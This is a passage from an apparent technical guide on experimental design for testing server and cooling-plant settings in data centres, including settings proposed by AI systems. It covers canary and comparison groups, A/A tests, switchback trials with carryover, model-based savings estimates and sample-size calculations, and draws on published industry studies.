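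The 10.9% increase is less reliable as a forecast, because a faster machine finishes its tasks sooner and receives more of the waiting work. If the amount of work is fixed, moving every machine to the new arrangement can't raise the total by 10.9%. The drop in task time is a better guide to the effect of promotion. The comparison machines probably lost little work to the canary. The company's clusters have more than 45,000 machines, so 700 machines doing 10.9% more work would take less than 0.2% from each of the others.

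Alternating machines suited this change because the location of a machine's temporary files has little effect on the machine next to it. Power caps applied to a whole chassis, so the engineers couldn't use alternating machines and instead put different settings on separate groups of machines. For this arrangement, Zhu and colleagues recommend groups with similar characteristics, a long enough trial, and measures less sensitive to load. They used data processed per second of processor time and per second of task time.

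The trial also tested a processor feature meant to speed up computation. For each hardware model, four groups of 120 machines ran side by side.

| Group | Power cap | Processor feature | Data per second of processor time, with a 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Off | Baseline |
| B | None | On | Not stated |
| C | 10% to 30% below the original limit | Off | 1% lower than A |
| D | 10% to 30% below the original limit | On | 5% higher than A |

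The engineers ran separate rounds with caps of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. Each round had its own uncapped machines, so a busy day affected all four groups. Tighter caps had larger effects, and the feature improved performance at every level.

The machines in group D differed from those in group A in two ways, so their 5% gain is not evidence that capping made them faster. The performance lost to the cap with the feature on is the difference between D and B. If that loss differs from the 1% gap between C and A, the two changes interact. In the constructed fleet, the operators could use four groups in the same way to separate the effects of slower fans and the lower cap.

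Microsoft then adopted a fairly conservative cap, which freed about 10 megawatts of provisioned power, meaning power it had reserved for its machines. The company could now install more machines within the same supply, but this figure doesn't measure a drop in electricity use. In the constructed fleet, lowering the cap from 650 to 600 watts would release 500 kilowatts of reserved power even if the servers used as much energy as before.

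### Facebook's search through server settings

Facebook used production trials to search for good settings as well as to check them. Its tool µSKU, which Sriraman, Dhanotia and Wenisch (2019), in *SoftSKU*, introduced, adjusts ordinary servers to suit the particular service they run. The tool covers seven settings:

- the clock speed of the cores
- the clock speed of the parts around them, such as the memory controller
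- the number of cores in use
- the division of the shared cache between instructions and data
- the prefetchers, which load data before a program asks for it
- two ways of managing memory in large blocks, called huge pages

Facebook's *Accelerometer and SoftSKU* describes µSKU, which chooses and deploys server settings automatically through A/B tests, in which some servers run one setting and others run another. *SoftSKU* reports performance gains of up to 7.2% over stock servers and up to 4.5% over the servers Facebook already had in production. The 4.5% is the relevant figure for a canary trial because it measures the gain over the incumbent, production servers that engineers had already tuned. A typical service may gain less.

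The search tested each setting separately, so it could miss combinations that work well together. Two settings that each help may also help less when combined. The measured gain of the winning setting is probably too high, because it was chosen as the highest of many measurements. Operators should run a new trial of the final combination against the incumbent before promoting it.

Some of µSKU's settings take effect only when a server starts. A restart clears caches and ends old processes, so a recently restarted canary can differ from its comparison group even if the setting has no effect. Operators can restart both groups and discard the warm-up data.

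### Drawing the two groups

Operators should first decide which servers are eligible. They might exclude those awaiting repair or running a service with no spare copy. They have to make these exclusions before assigning servers to the canary and comparison groups, and apply them to both. The result then covers only the kind of server that was eligible.

Random assignment is the best protection against differences nobody thought of, but it can leave visible ones. Suppose 40% of the constructed fleet's servers come from an older batch that uses 5% more energy per unit of work. In two random groups of 100, the share of older servers will differ by about 7 percentage points in a typical draw:

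$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.4\times0.6}{100}}\approx0.07.$$

That imbalance alone shifts the measured saving by about 0.35 percentage points. The operators can prevent it by drawing 40 older and 60 newer servers for each group. This also removes the difference between batches from the random error, which lowers the standard error from 0.71 to about 0.62 points.

Machines can also be matched in pairs. For two neighbouring racks of the same age with similar work, a coin toss can decide which one receives the proposed setting. Microsoft's fixed alternation was close to this, but a fixed pattern can coincide with a pattern in the hardware. For example, if every even-numbered machine sat nearer the warm end of a rack, the effect of position would look like an effect of the setting.

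Large operators have since published evidence on what to match. *ServiceLab* (Chow, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta tests changes for lost performance before release. Across 21.5 million benchmark records, nearly complete hardware details and the operating system's kernel version together explained 89% of the variation in processor results. Machine type, processor architecture and kernel version alone explained 87%. The speed and maker of the memory mattered very little.

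For real services, the data centre's region and the processor's turbo mode also mattered. Turbo mode temporarily raises the clock speed when power and temperature allow. Meta turns it off in its tests to reduce noise, but a canary trial of a power cap should leave it at its normal setting, because lowering turbo speeds may be one of the cap's main effects.

Chow and colleagues found differences of about 2% even among machines with the same processor model, caused by the clock speed of the cache and memory controller. Meta's cloud doesn't let a tester select machines by that speed. The difference is as large as the whole saving predicted in the constructed trial, so operators should match machines on the factors they can see and assign them to groups at random to account for the rest.

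Google now uses large, carefully matched groups. *How Google Does It* (Vaish and Chen, 2026) explains that the company divides its fleet into 1% subsets, each with a proportional share of every machine generation in every cluster. An experiment uses one subset for the change and another for comparison, and both roll out at the same pace. When the machine types in the two groups didn't match closely in just two clusters, the data shifted by 0.2% to 0.3%. A shift of that size matters because most of the improvements Google tests are below 1%.

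Google applies changes to whole machines, even when a change concerns a piece of software. The change may help one program use the cache better and also help another program on the same machine, so a test of the first program alone would miss part of the benefit. The analysts also match jobs in one group with comparable jobs in the other and use several weeks of data. Vaish and Chen call 1% of the fleet the "sweet spot" between risk and precision, but that can be too few machines for a smaller company. In the constructed fleet, 1% is only 100 servers, too few for the operators' rule.

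### How a bad comparison looks in the data

**Healthy or idle canaries.** Operators naturally prefer to try a risky change on healthy or idle machines. Suppose they choose 100 servers that used 95 units of energy per unit of work last week, when the fleet averaged 100. If half of that advantage came from an easy week, the same servers will average about 97.5 next week even if the change has no effect. The change will then seem to save 2.5% compared with ordinary servers, but to increase energy use by 2.6% compared with the same servers' previous week.

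If the canaries are less busy than the comparison group, a proposal can look worse on energy and better on the guardrails than it should. Suppose a server draws 300 watts when idle and another 200 at its normal load. With 10% less work it draws 480 watts, so it uses about 6.7% more energy per unit of work. A proposal that saves 2% would then appear to raise energy use per unit of work by about 4.5%. These canaries would also run cool and rarely reach the cap, which would flatter the temperature and throughput results. A difference in load between the groups before the trial begins is the warning sign.

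The groups can also become less comparable after assignment. If technicians replace three overheating canary servers with healthy ones, the canary group's average temperature falls because of the replacement. Operators should analyze all servers in their originally assigned groups and include any that shut down in the results.

Machines of different ages often differ in other ways too. Microsoft's data platform has more than 20 hardware generations, and its older machines are substantially busier because engineers have had longer to learn how hard they can push them. New canary machines would therefore differ from an old comparison group in both efficiency and load. This gap exists before the trial and shrinks when analysts compare servers of the same generation.

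Work, like warm air, can spill over from the canary onto the comparison machines. Suppose a power cap makes the canary complete 1% less work, and the total amount of work is fixed. If the canary is half of the pool, the other half has to do 1% more, so the measured gap is 2%, twice the real loss. If the canary is 100 servers in 10,000, each of the others takes on only about 0.01% more, so the measured gap is close to the real 1% loss.

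*LAVA* (2024) describes how Google tested a new way of placing virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical host. Engineers split the hosts in a pool into halves and applied the new method to one half. They also ran it on four entire pools, partly to check that the split hadn't distorted behaviour, and partly because they could measure stranding accurately only for an entire pool. Stranding is spare capacity that no new virtual machine can use. The method later raised the share of empty hosts across the fleet by 4 percentage points for one family of virtual machines, which agreed with the split trials.

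Microsoft's engineers compared the month before they rolled out the new task limits with the month after. The data processed rose by a statistically significant 9%, while task delays stayed the same. But the significance test shows only that the two months differed. A change in customers' jobs could explain part of the gain, although a set of benchmark jobs also ran 6% faster.

Observing a comparison group throughout the trial helps separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the season. The energy figures in this hypothetical example are in units of energy per unit of work.

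| Group | Two weeks before | Two weeks of the trial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 101.0 | 97.0 | −4.0 |
| Comparison | 100.0 | 98.5 | −1.5 |

Compared with its past performance, the canary appears to save 4 units, but the comparison group also improved by 1.5 because the weather was cooler. The best estimate of the saving is the difference, 2.5 units, if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the proposal.

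Subtracting earlier readings also adds their noise. If each server's readings have variance $\sigma^2$ in both periods and correlation $\rho$ between periods, the variance of its change is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, which is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only when $\rho$ exceeds 0.5. Operators can calculate $\rho$ from old logs and decide before the trial whether to subtract.

Measuring the two groups with different equipment can distort the comparison, and delays are especially easy to mismeasure. *Taming Performance Variability caused by Client-Side Hardware Configuration* (Antoniou, Volos and Sazeides, 2024) studied the client machines that send test requests and time the replies. A client's core can take from 2 to 200 microseconds to wake from sleep, while the service under test may need only 10 microseconds for a request. The client's settings changed the conclusions of some experiments, yet only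 two of the 20 recent papers it reviewed specified those settings. In a fleet trial, the same clients should measure both groups and should stay on the incumbent.

### Testing the incumbent against itself

Operators can find many of these errors by running the incumbent setting on both groups, which software engineers call an A/A test. Because the setting is the same, any clear difference must come from the choice of groups, the measurements or the analysis.

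The easiest version uses old logs. The constructed fleet's analysts could take two weeks of data, draw two groups of 100 by the planned method, calculate the "saving", and repeat this 1,000 times. The results should centre on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.71 points, and about 50 of the 1,000 intervals should exclude zero. If the standard deviation is 1.2, about 250 intervals will exclude zero, and the planned analysis would give false alarms five times as often as it should. A likely cause is servers that heat up together.

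Meta uses a similar method on live tests. For many services, it compares a new result directly with the differences seen in A/A tests over the previous two weeks. Google uses A/A trials to establish a "noise floor" and considers a change worth rolling out only if the result is well above that floor.

Operators can find problems caused by the act of applying a setting if they run a live trial that writes the current values to the canary machines, using the same software, and the same restart if there is one, that they will use for the proposal. Old logs can't reveal these problems. Operators also have to choose the machines the same way they will for the proposal, because a random draw from the logs won't expose the bias of an engineer who picks canaries by hand.

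| Error | Incumbent-only comparison that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Healthy or idle canaries | Planned canary against planned comparison group, before the trial |
| Differing hardware age | The same comparison, overall and within each generation |
| Spillover | During the trial, comparison machines near the canary against distant ones |
| Comparison at another time | The same machines in two successive periods |
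| Different measuring equipment | One group of machines, measured by both sets of equipment |

Spillover needs a separate check because running the incumbent setting doesn't reveal how warm air from servers running the proposed setting will affect their neighbours. In the earlier alternating example, incumbent servers beside the canary servers drew 503 watts, while those in distant racks drew 500. Both groups had the same setting, so the extra 3 watts came from being near the canary servers.

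An incumbent-only trial should also test whether the analysis can detect a known difference, because an analysis that never raises a false alarm may be unable to detect anything. Meta's engineers add an artificial slowdown to one side of some A/A tests and check whether their analysis detects it. In the constructed fleet, analysts could lower one group's logged energy readings by 2% and count how often the analysis finds the saving.

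Even a well-tested method makes mistakes when the effects are tiny. On Meta's largest platform, which raises an alarm for slowdowns as small as 0.01%, Chow and colleagues estimate that 21% of alarms are false and that the tests miss roughly 32% of real slowdowns. A single clean A/A trial is also weak evidence. With 100 servers in each group, its 95% interval extends about 1.4 points either side of the result, so a bias of half a point would usually go unnoticed, yet it could decide the outcome of a trial where the minimum worthwhile improvement is 1%. Operators have a much better chance of finding such a bias with repeated draws from several months of logs.

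## Testing a change on a single plant by alternating in time

The constructed fleet has only one cooling plant, so when an AI system proposes a change to it, no second plant can keep running the incumbent. Operators of a particle accelerator or a glass furnace have the same problem. They can still limit the trial by applying the change only for short periods or by applying only a small part of it. The comparison group is then the same plant at other times.

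Suppose the example plant supplies water at 12 °C and the AI system proposes 14 °C. Warmer water saves electricity in the chillers, the machines that cool the water, but the fans that blow air across the water coils may have to run faster. The plant draws 1 megawatt to remove the servers' 5 megawatts of heat. The main measure is the plant's electricity use per unit of electricity used by the servers, scaled to average 100 at the current 12 °C setting.

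### Small steps around the working point

In *Evolutionary Operation* (1957), the statistician George Box proposed that factories run small planned experiments during normal production. He argued that a plant should produce information about how to improve it as well as its product. The changes are small enough that the product stays saleable, and the plant's ordinary staff can run them for months. But each change has a smaller effect than the normal variation from run to run, so the staff repeat the same set of changes in cycles until the average results differ clearly.

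In the constructed plant, the operators vary the water temperature by half a degree and the pump speed by 3 percentage points above and below their present values. In each 30-hour cycle, they run five settings for six hours each, in a new random order.

| Water temperature | Pump speed | Energy, first cycle | Energy, average of 16 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.0 °C (incumbent) | 70% | 100.6 | 100.1 |
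| 11.5 °C | 67% | 101.9 | 100.9 |
| 12.5 °C | 67% | 97.2 | 98.7 |
| 11.5 °C | 73% | 102.5 | 101.4 |
| 12.5 °C | 73% | 100.4 | 99.0 |

The effect of temperature is the average of the two warm settings minus the average of the two cold ones. In the first cycle it is

$$\frac{97.2+100.4}{2}-\frac{101.9+102.5}{2}=-3.4.$$

The effect of pump speed, calculated the same way, is +1.9. Every reading counts towards both effects, so the operators can test two settings with the number of readings they would need to test one.

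If single readings have a standard deviation of 4, the standard error of an effect from one cycle is also 4. The 95% interval for the temperature effect runs from −11.2 to +4.4, which is too wide to show whether warmer water saves energy. After $n$ cycles the standard error is $4/\sqrt{n}$, so after 16 cycles, or 20 days, it is 1. The temperature effect is now −2.3, with an interval from about −4.3 to −0.3, so warmer water very probably saves energy. The pump effect is 0.4, which could easily be noise. The four outer settings average 100.0, almost the same as the incumbent's 100.1. If the incumbent were already the best setting, the outer four should have done worse.

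The operators now move the working point to 12.5 °C and start again around it. Since a full degree saved about 2.3%, this half-degree move should save a little over 1%. Reaching 14 °C would take four such moves, counting this one, or 80 days at 20 days each. The operators should fix the number of cycles in advance or use a test that allows for repeated looks, because checking after every cycle and stopping at the first clear result produces extra false alarms.

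Smaller steps are safer but take much longer to test. If the effect is proportional to the step, halving the step means it takes four times as many cycles to detect the effect. Some changes can't be divided into smaller steps at all. In one of the buildings where Luo and colleagues tested their cooling controller, at a load of about 700 kilowatts of heat, running two chillers took more power than running one, but at 2,800 kilowatts it took less. There is no step between one chiller and two that operators could use to test the direction of the effect. For a change like this, or for a whole new control rule, they have to apply the complete proposal and limit how long it runs.

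### Switching back and forth

In a switchback trial, operators alternate between the proposed and current settings on the same equipment. Each stretch under one setting is a block. Alternating many times is much better than comparing one month with the next, because weather and workload change from month to month. If the blocks are short, these changes affect both settings about equally.

The order of the settings should be random. If operators alternate them in six-hour blocks, starting with the proposal at midnight, the proposal always runs from midnight to 6 a.m. and from noon to 6 p.m., and any difference between those hours and the rest of the day looks like an effect of the proposal. Zhu and colleagues describe a version for Microsoft's servers that switches every five hours rather than every 24, to avoid day-of-week effects. Five-hour blocks start at different times each day, so over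 five days each setting runs at every hour of the day two or three times. They found the method hard to use on a production cluster, where frequent reconfiguration is difficult and the workload changes between intervals.

**Carryover**, the effect of one block's setting on measurements in the next, can be as large as the saving itself. Suppose the constructed plant's pipes and tank hold 250 cubic metres of water. When the setting changes from 12 °C to 14 °C, that water absorbs about 580 kilowatt-hours of heat as it warms, which the chillers would otherwise have removed. This saves about 116 kilowatt-hours of electricity, or 1.9% of the 6,000 that the plant uses in six hours. When the setting changes back, the chillers have to remove the same heat, which adds to the electricity use measured in the incumbent's block.

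If the operators switch at every block, the proposal appears to save 3.9% even if 14 °C is no more efficient than 12 °C. With random order, only about half the blocks follow a switch, but the false saving is still 1.9%. Carryover can also hide a real saving if the plant needs hours to settle into a more efficient state, because part of each proposal block then measures the incumbent.

Temperatures and power take time to settle after a setting changes, so operators usually discard the data from the start of each block. They can find out how much to discard by changing the setting once before the trial and timing how long the readings take to settle. If settling takes two hours, they discard the first two hours of each block.

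| Block length | Blocks in 25 days | Share of hours kept |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 200 | 33% |
| 6 hours | 100 | 67% |
| 12 hours | 50 | 83% |
| 24 hours | 25 | 92% |

Three-hour blocks waste most of the data. With 24-hour blocks the operators keep nearly all of it, but they have only 12 or 13 blocks of each setting, and a few hot days could skew the result. Six hours is a reasonable compromise here. Operators have less choice with slower equipment. A furnace that takes a day to settle might need three-day blocks, and 100 of them would take 300 days.

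### How often to toss the coin

*Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) works out the best times to randomise when the experimenter knows how long carryover lasts and little else. In one example, a ride-hailing company wants to test new prices. Giving them to half the drivers in a city would also affect the other half, so the company has to treat the city as a single unit, like a cooling plant.

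They divide the trial into $T$ periods and assume that a reading depends on the setting in its own period and the $m$ periods before it, but on nothing earlier. They want to estimate

$$\tau=\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\left[Y_t(1)-Y_t(0)\right],$$

where $Y_t(1)$ is the reading in period $t$ if the proposal has been in force for that period and the previous $m$, and $Y_t(0)$ is the reading if the incumbent has. This is the right quantity for a decision about promotion, because after promotion the proposal stays on.

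If carryover lasts $m$ periods, a reading is usable only when the setting has been the same for $m+1$ periods in a row. For example, suppose a trial has four periods, a carryover of one period, and a fair coin toss before each period to choose the setting. If the tosses give proposal, proposal, incumbent, incumbent, the usable readings are those from the second and fourth periods. The third still contains carryover from the proposal. Any two consecutive periods had a one-in-four chance of both being on the proposal, and the same chance of both being on the incumbent, so each usable reading gets a weight of four. The estimate is $(4Y_2-4Y_4)/3$. The average of such estimates over all possible coin tosses equals the true effect.

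Tossing the coin too often leaves few runs long enough to be usable, while tossing it too rarely leaves few independent comparisons. Bojinov and colleagues look for the schedule with the smallest worst-case error, assuming the readings stay within fixed bounds. The best schedule tosses a fair coin once per carryover length, except that the first and last blocks are twice as long. With 12 periods and a carryover of two, the tosses come before periods 1, 5, 7 and 9. The spacing depends on how many hours carryover lasts, so if it lasts two hours, the operators should toss every two hours whether they record readings hourly or half-hourly.

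In a simulation with 120 periods and a carryover of two periods, tossing the coin before every period gave an error variance about 26% higher than the best schedule, while tossing it every three periods gave a variance only 4% higher. Avoiding a schedule that is much too fast matters more than finding the exact best one.

Underestimating the carryover is worse than overestimating it. In another simulation, the true effect was 3 and carryover lasted two periods. When the experimenters assumed three periods, the estimates still averaged about 3, but their variance rose by half. When they assumed one, the estimates averaged about 2, a third too low, and a longer trial would not have corrected the error. Operators who are unsure should therefore assume a slightly longer carryover than they expect.

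Experimenters can also estimate carryover from the trials themselves by running one trial that assumes a short carryover and another that assumes a longer one, then testing whether the two estimates differ. This takes a lot of data. In a simulation with a true carryover of two periods, the test gave clear evidence against a carryover of one only once the trial had 2,010 periods. The paper recommends more than 100 carryover lengths for each such test. On a physical plant, watching the temperatures settle takes much less data.

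Anyone who applies their formula to energy data should first subtract a fixed number, such as last month's average, from every reading. In one of the simulations, every reading was 10 whatever the setting, so the true effect was zero, but the estimates had a standard deviation of about 5. This happens because the coin produces more usable periods for one setting than for the other, while the weights are based on equal chances. When readings are far from zero, the error from this imbalance is much larger than the effect. Subtracting a constant chosen before the trial removes most of this error and leaves the average estimate unchanged.

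The coin tosses also allow a statistical test. The analyst assumes that the proposal had no effect on any reading, draws thousands of new schedules in the same way as the original, and recalculates the effect for each one from the same readings. If only 3% of the redrawn schedules give a larger effect than the real one, in either direction, the $p$-value is 0.03. The test needs no model of the weather or the plant, and it remains valid if the assumed carryover is wrong.

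Alternating settings in time assumes that a reading doesn't depend on future settings. A plant operator who knows the next block's setting may break this assumption by cooling the building early to prepare for it. The people running the trial should fix the schedule beforehand and, where safety allows, keep it from anyone who could act on it.

### A 25-day trial of warmer water

The constructed plant could follow the optimal schedule and choose its setting by coin toss every two hours, but that would mean about 150 changes of setting over 25 days. Random six-hour blocks need about 50, which causes less wear on valves and compressors. The calculation of the optimal schedule does not include wear, so the operators choose six-hour blocks and discard the data from the first two hours of each.

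They want to detect a 2% saving. Block averages vary with a standard deviation of 4%, measured on the four hours they keep. With 50 blocks of each setting, the standard error of the difference is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{50}}=0.8\text{ percentage points}.$$

For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the measured saving must exceed $1.645\times0.8$, or about 1.3%. If the true saving is 2%, the measured saving exceeds this threshold in about 80% of trials. If neighbouring blocks vary independently, the operators therefore need 100 blocks, which take 600 hours (25 days).

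Tossing a coin for each time slot could still give the proposal too many cool nights. A better plan is to pair each slot on one day with the same slot on the next day and toss a coin to decide which of the two gets the proposal. Both settings then run equally often at each time of day. The trial lasts 26 days so that the last pair is complete.

If the true saving is 2%, the operators need about 200 blocks of each setting, or 100 days, to show with the same reliability that the saving is above the 1% minimum and not just above zero. The season will have changed by then, so they might prefer to test a larger change with a larger expected saving, provided it passes the bounds check, or to use a less noisy measure.

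The operators can limit the size of the step as well as the time. A few blocks at 13 °C before any at 14 °C would show whether the servers' inlet air stays within its limits. Those blocks test safety and don't count towards the main result, because the operators froze the proposal at 14 °C.

### Live trials on cooling plants and wind farms

Luo and colleagues' two trials are among the best published examples of alternation on a single plant. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At each site, the AI controller and the existing rule-based controller alternated daily for three months. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week once a fortnight. The researchers discarded data from the first two hours after each handover.

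To adjust for weather and demand, they also sorted the hours into groups with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group. For example, suppose the incumbent uses 80 units of energy in a cool hour and 120 in a hot one, and the proposal saves 2% in both. If 60% of the proposal's hours are cool but only 40% of the incumbent's are, the raw averages are 94.1 and 104, an apparent saving of 9.5%. Comparing the controllers separately in cool and hot hours gives the correct 2%.

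Outdoor temperature is safe to adjust for because no controller can change it. Cooling load is less safe because a controller can reduce it by letting the building get warmer, and adjusting for load would then hide part of the controller's effect.

If daily energy use varied by 10% after adjustment, which is a guess, a 90-day trial would have a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, and the measured savings of 9% and 13% would both be well above zero. The baseline was also fair, because the engineers had tuned the rule-based controller while preparing the sites for AI control, so the AI system was compared with a better controller than the sites originally had. Google's 2018 figure of around 30% savings came from a weaker before-and-after comparison.

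The result is also harder to apply to a frozen proposal because the AI controller retrained every day on the latest data and the engineers fixed its software during the trial, so the savings came from a changing series of controllers. The savings grew over time, and the researchers suggest three possible reasons: better training, the software fixes, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. The trial can't separate them. The controller also saved less in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment was near full capacity. Both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, so a site with long, hot summers should expect smaller savings than the headline figures.

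Daily alternation also suits only some actions. A change in water flow takes effect within about five minutes. The chillers' start and stop order can change only every few weeks, and the researchers left it out of the trial. Two hours is probably long enough for the water loop, but heavy concrete floors may hold heat for longer. A single plant also allows only one test at a time, and the researchers had no time to find out which parts of their controller produced the savings.

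*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes an AI controller that handed control back to the existing rules whenever it found no safe action. In a trial of such a controller, operators should count the hours under the existing rules after a handover as part of the proposed change, since the same handovers would happen after promotion. The survey describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

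Wind farm engineers use the same method and call it a toggle test. A turbine leaves slower, rougher air behind it, called a wake, which reduces the output of the turbine downwind. In wake steering, a control rule turns the front turbine slightly away from the wind to push its wake aside. The front turbine loses some power and the one behind gains some, so engineers measure their combined output. They switch the rule on and off many times and compare the output with it on and off during periods of similar wind speed and direction.

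Carryover between neighbouring turbines is brief. At 8 metres a second, air takes 100 seconds to travel 800 metres, so the engineers need to discard only a few minutes of data after each switch. But the rule matters only when one turbine is directly downwind of another, which limits the useful data. If the wind blows from the right direction 5% of the time, half a year of toggling provides about 219 useful hours, or about 110 for each setting.

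### Savings measured against a model

Live trials like these are rare for data centres. The September 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* examined 28 studies of facility control methods. Eighteen tested their method only in simulation or on recorded data, two used a physical testbed or a field deployment, and three reported results from a production facility. The other five were analytical or measurement studies. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so a few may be in the wrong category, and companies often don't publish their trials. Even so, the review's 95% interval for the share tested only in simulation or on recorded data is 46% to 82%.

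None of the 28 accounted for water use. Many cooling plants evaporate water to get rid of heat, so a proposal can save electricity by using more water. A trial that changes how the cooling towers run should include water use as a guardrail measure.

When operators have no live comparison, they usually calculate savings against a model of what the plant would have used under the incumbent. If the model overestimates that energy use by $b$, the calculated saving is $S+b$, where $S$ is the true saving. More data reduces random error but not $b$. For example, if technicians clean the chillers in the week the proposal starts and the model was fitted to the dirty chillers, the calculated saving will include the effect of the cleaning throughout the trial. In a switchback trial, both settings run on the clean chillers, so this effect cancels out.

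*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports savings of up to 4.09% from AI control of a data centre's cooling. The figure comes from a digital twin, a detailed simulation calibrated to records from a real facility. The twin predicted the cooling plant's total power with an average error of 1.86%, which is good accuracy, and many of its errors cancel because both controllers being compared ran in the same twin. But a simulator's match with past records is weak evidence of its accuracy at settings the plant has never used.

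The best AI controller chose colder water than the incumbent. In the twin, this cut pump power by more than it raised chiller power, which accounts for part of the extra saving. That part could shrink or disappear if the real chillers lose more efficiency with colder water than the simulated ones. Zhang and colleagues call for broader tests in real data centres. In this data centre, a few weeks of switching between the two controllers would show whether the extra saving holds.

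In a second study, *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) trained a model on a year of records from the Frontier supercomputer to predict the power used by cooling and other support equipment. They counted any power above the prediction as waste, and counted zero when power was below it. This waste totaled about 85 megawatt-hours for the year, and they estimate that small changes to temperature and flow could recover up to 96% of it.

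Ordinary prediction error could produce a total of this size without any waste. On test data, the model's predictions were off by an average of 0.026 megawatts. If errors above and below balance, counting only the positive ones gives an average of 0.013 megawatts. Over the 8,300 hours of records, that adds up to about 108 megawatt-hours, more than the reported waste. The test error may be too low, because the researchers chose the test readings at random from the same year, and many were taken only ten minutes from a reading used in training. The reported waste could also be too low, because the model would treat any waste that was present all year as normal.

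Jadhav and Liu estimated the recoverable part by replaying the year with warmer water or less flow while keeping the returning water at its recorded temperature. On a real machine giving off the same heat, less flow would make the returning water warmer. Calculations like these are an easy way to choose which proposals deserve a trial, but they are not evidence for promotion.

Operators who have to rely on a model should at least give it an A/A test, using incumbent periods that were not used to fit it. The calculated saving should be close to zero in every season. If it varies between −2% and +2%, a calculated saving of 2% from the proposed change is very little evidence of a real saving.

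A model is more useful inside a switchback trial. The operators of the constructed plant could predict each block's energy use from the outdoor temperature and the servers' load, subtract the prediction from the measurement, and compare the differences under the two settings. A model that predicts 3% too high throughout the trial does not bias the comparison, because the error affects both settings equally. If the subtraction reduces the standard deviation between blocks from 4% to 2.5%, the operators need only 20 blocks of each setting to detect a 2% saving, and the trial takes 10 days instead of 25.

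## How much data a claim of improvement needs

With 100 canary servers and 100 comparison servers, the operators of the constructed fleet would promote a proposal with a real 2% saving only about 29% of the time. Before starting a trial, they can calculate how many servers they need from the variation between servers, the smallest saving that matters to them, and the false positive and false negative rates they will accept.

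### The sample-size formula

Suppose each server's energy per unit of work, averaged over three days, varies around the fleet's average with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 5%. With $n$ servers in each group, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

A useless proposal should rarely pass, so the operators require the measured saving to exceed $z_\alpha$ standard errors. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645, because 5% of a bell curve lies above that point. A good proposal should usually pass, so its true effect $d$ has to lie far enough above the threshold that bad luck seldom pulls the measurement below it. For 80% power that extra distance, $z_\beta$, is 0.842 standard errors. Together,

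$$d=(z_\alpha+z_\beta)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{2(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\sigma^2}{d^2}.$$

With these error rates, $n$ is about $12.37\,\sigma^2/d^2$. Detecting a 2% saving takes 78 servers per group ($12.37\times25/4=77.3$, rounded up). *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) gives the two-sided version and a common rule of thumb, $16\sigma^2/d^2$, which comes to 100 servers per group here.

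The meaning of $d$ depends on the claim. In a superiority test, which checks whether the proposal is better, $d$ is the true gain minus the value it has to beat. If the true saving is 2%, $d$ is 2 when the operators only want to show that the saving is above zero, and 1 when they want to show that it exceeds their 1% minimum. *Non-inferiority versus superiority drug claims* (Ganju and Rom, 2017) similarly distinguishes statistical superiority from clinical superiority, which also requires a gain large enough to matter to patients.

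A non-inferiority test checks whether a guardrail measure has stayed within its margin. For this test, $d$ is the margin minus the true worsening. The table assumes that throughput also varies by 5% between servers.

| Claim | True effect | $d$ | Servers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving is above zero | 2% saving | 2 | 78 |
| Saving is above the 1% minimum | 2% saving | 1 | 310 |
| Throughput loss is below 1% | No loss | 1 | 310 |
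| Throughput loss is below 1% | 0.3% loss | 0.7 | 631 |
| Throughput loss is below 1% | 0.5% gain | 1.5 | 138 |

If the operators only wanted to show some saving, the guardrail would set the size of the trial, because its margin is half the predicted saving and halving $d$ quadruples $n$. The guardrail needs more servers because of this smaller margin, not because it is a non-inferiority test. Dunn, Copas and Brocklehurst (2018), in *Superiority and non-inferiority*, point out that the formula is the same for both kinds of test when the measure is continuous, and call it a misconception that non-inferiority trials need to be much larger. If throughput varied by only 2% between servers, 50 servers per group would be enough for the guardrail, so operators should estimate $\sigma$ separately for each measure from old logs.

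Planners usually assume the true loss is zero. *Through the looking glass*, a guide to non-inferiority trials in medicine, notes that the required sample size falls considerably if the new treatment is slightly better. A lower power cap, however, is more likely to make performance slightly worse. In Microsoft's trial, a 10% cut reduced performance by 1%, and the constructed proposal cuts the cap by 8%. A true loss of 0.3% would double the required sample size. If the true loss equals the margin, $d$ is zero and adding servers will not help.

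The written rule for the constructed fleet uses 95% intervals, so a decision based on the lower end of the interval is a one-sided test at 2.5%. Using 1.96 instead of 1.645 raises the data requirements from 78 to 99 and from 310 to 393. The examples below keep the 5% tests, which match 90% intervals and allow twice as many false promotions.

When a trial needs more servers than are available, raising the margin reduces the number needed but changes the question being tested. *What differences are detected by superiority trials*, which examined 200 clinical trials, warns that researchers often start with a small difference and then increase it until the required sample is feasible. With 100 servers per group, the smallest $d$ that can be detected with 80% power is about 1.8%. The operators could raise the throughput margin from 1% to 1.8% to match, but they would then be willing to accept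 losses they had previously called unacceptable.

**Several guardrails.** A proposal has to pass every test, so 80% power for each test gives it less than 80% overall. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) describe Spotify's decision rule in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. They correct for the lost power by dividing the permitted chance of missing a good change, $\beta$, equally among the tests. The constructed trial has one gain and three guardrails, so each test gets a quarter of 20%, or 5%, and needs 95% power. This raises $z_\beta$ to 1.645 and the number of servers needed from 310 to 542. The correction holds however the measures are related, which makes it somewhat cautious.

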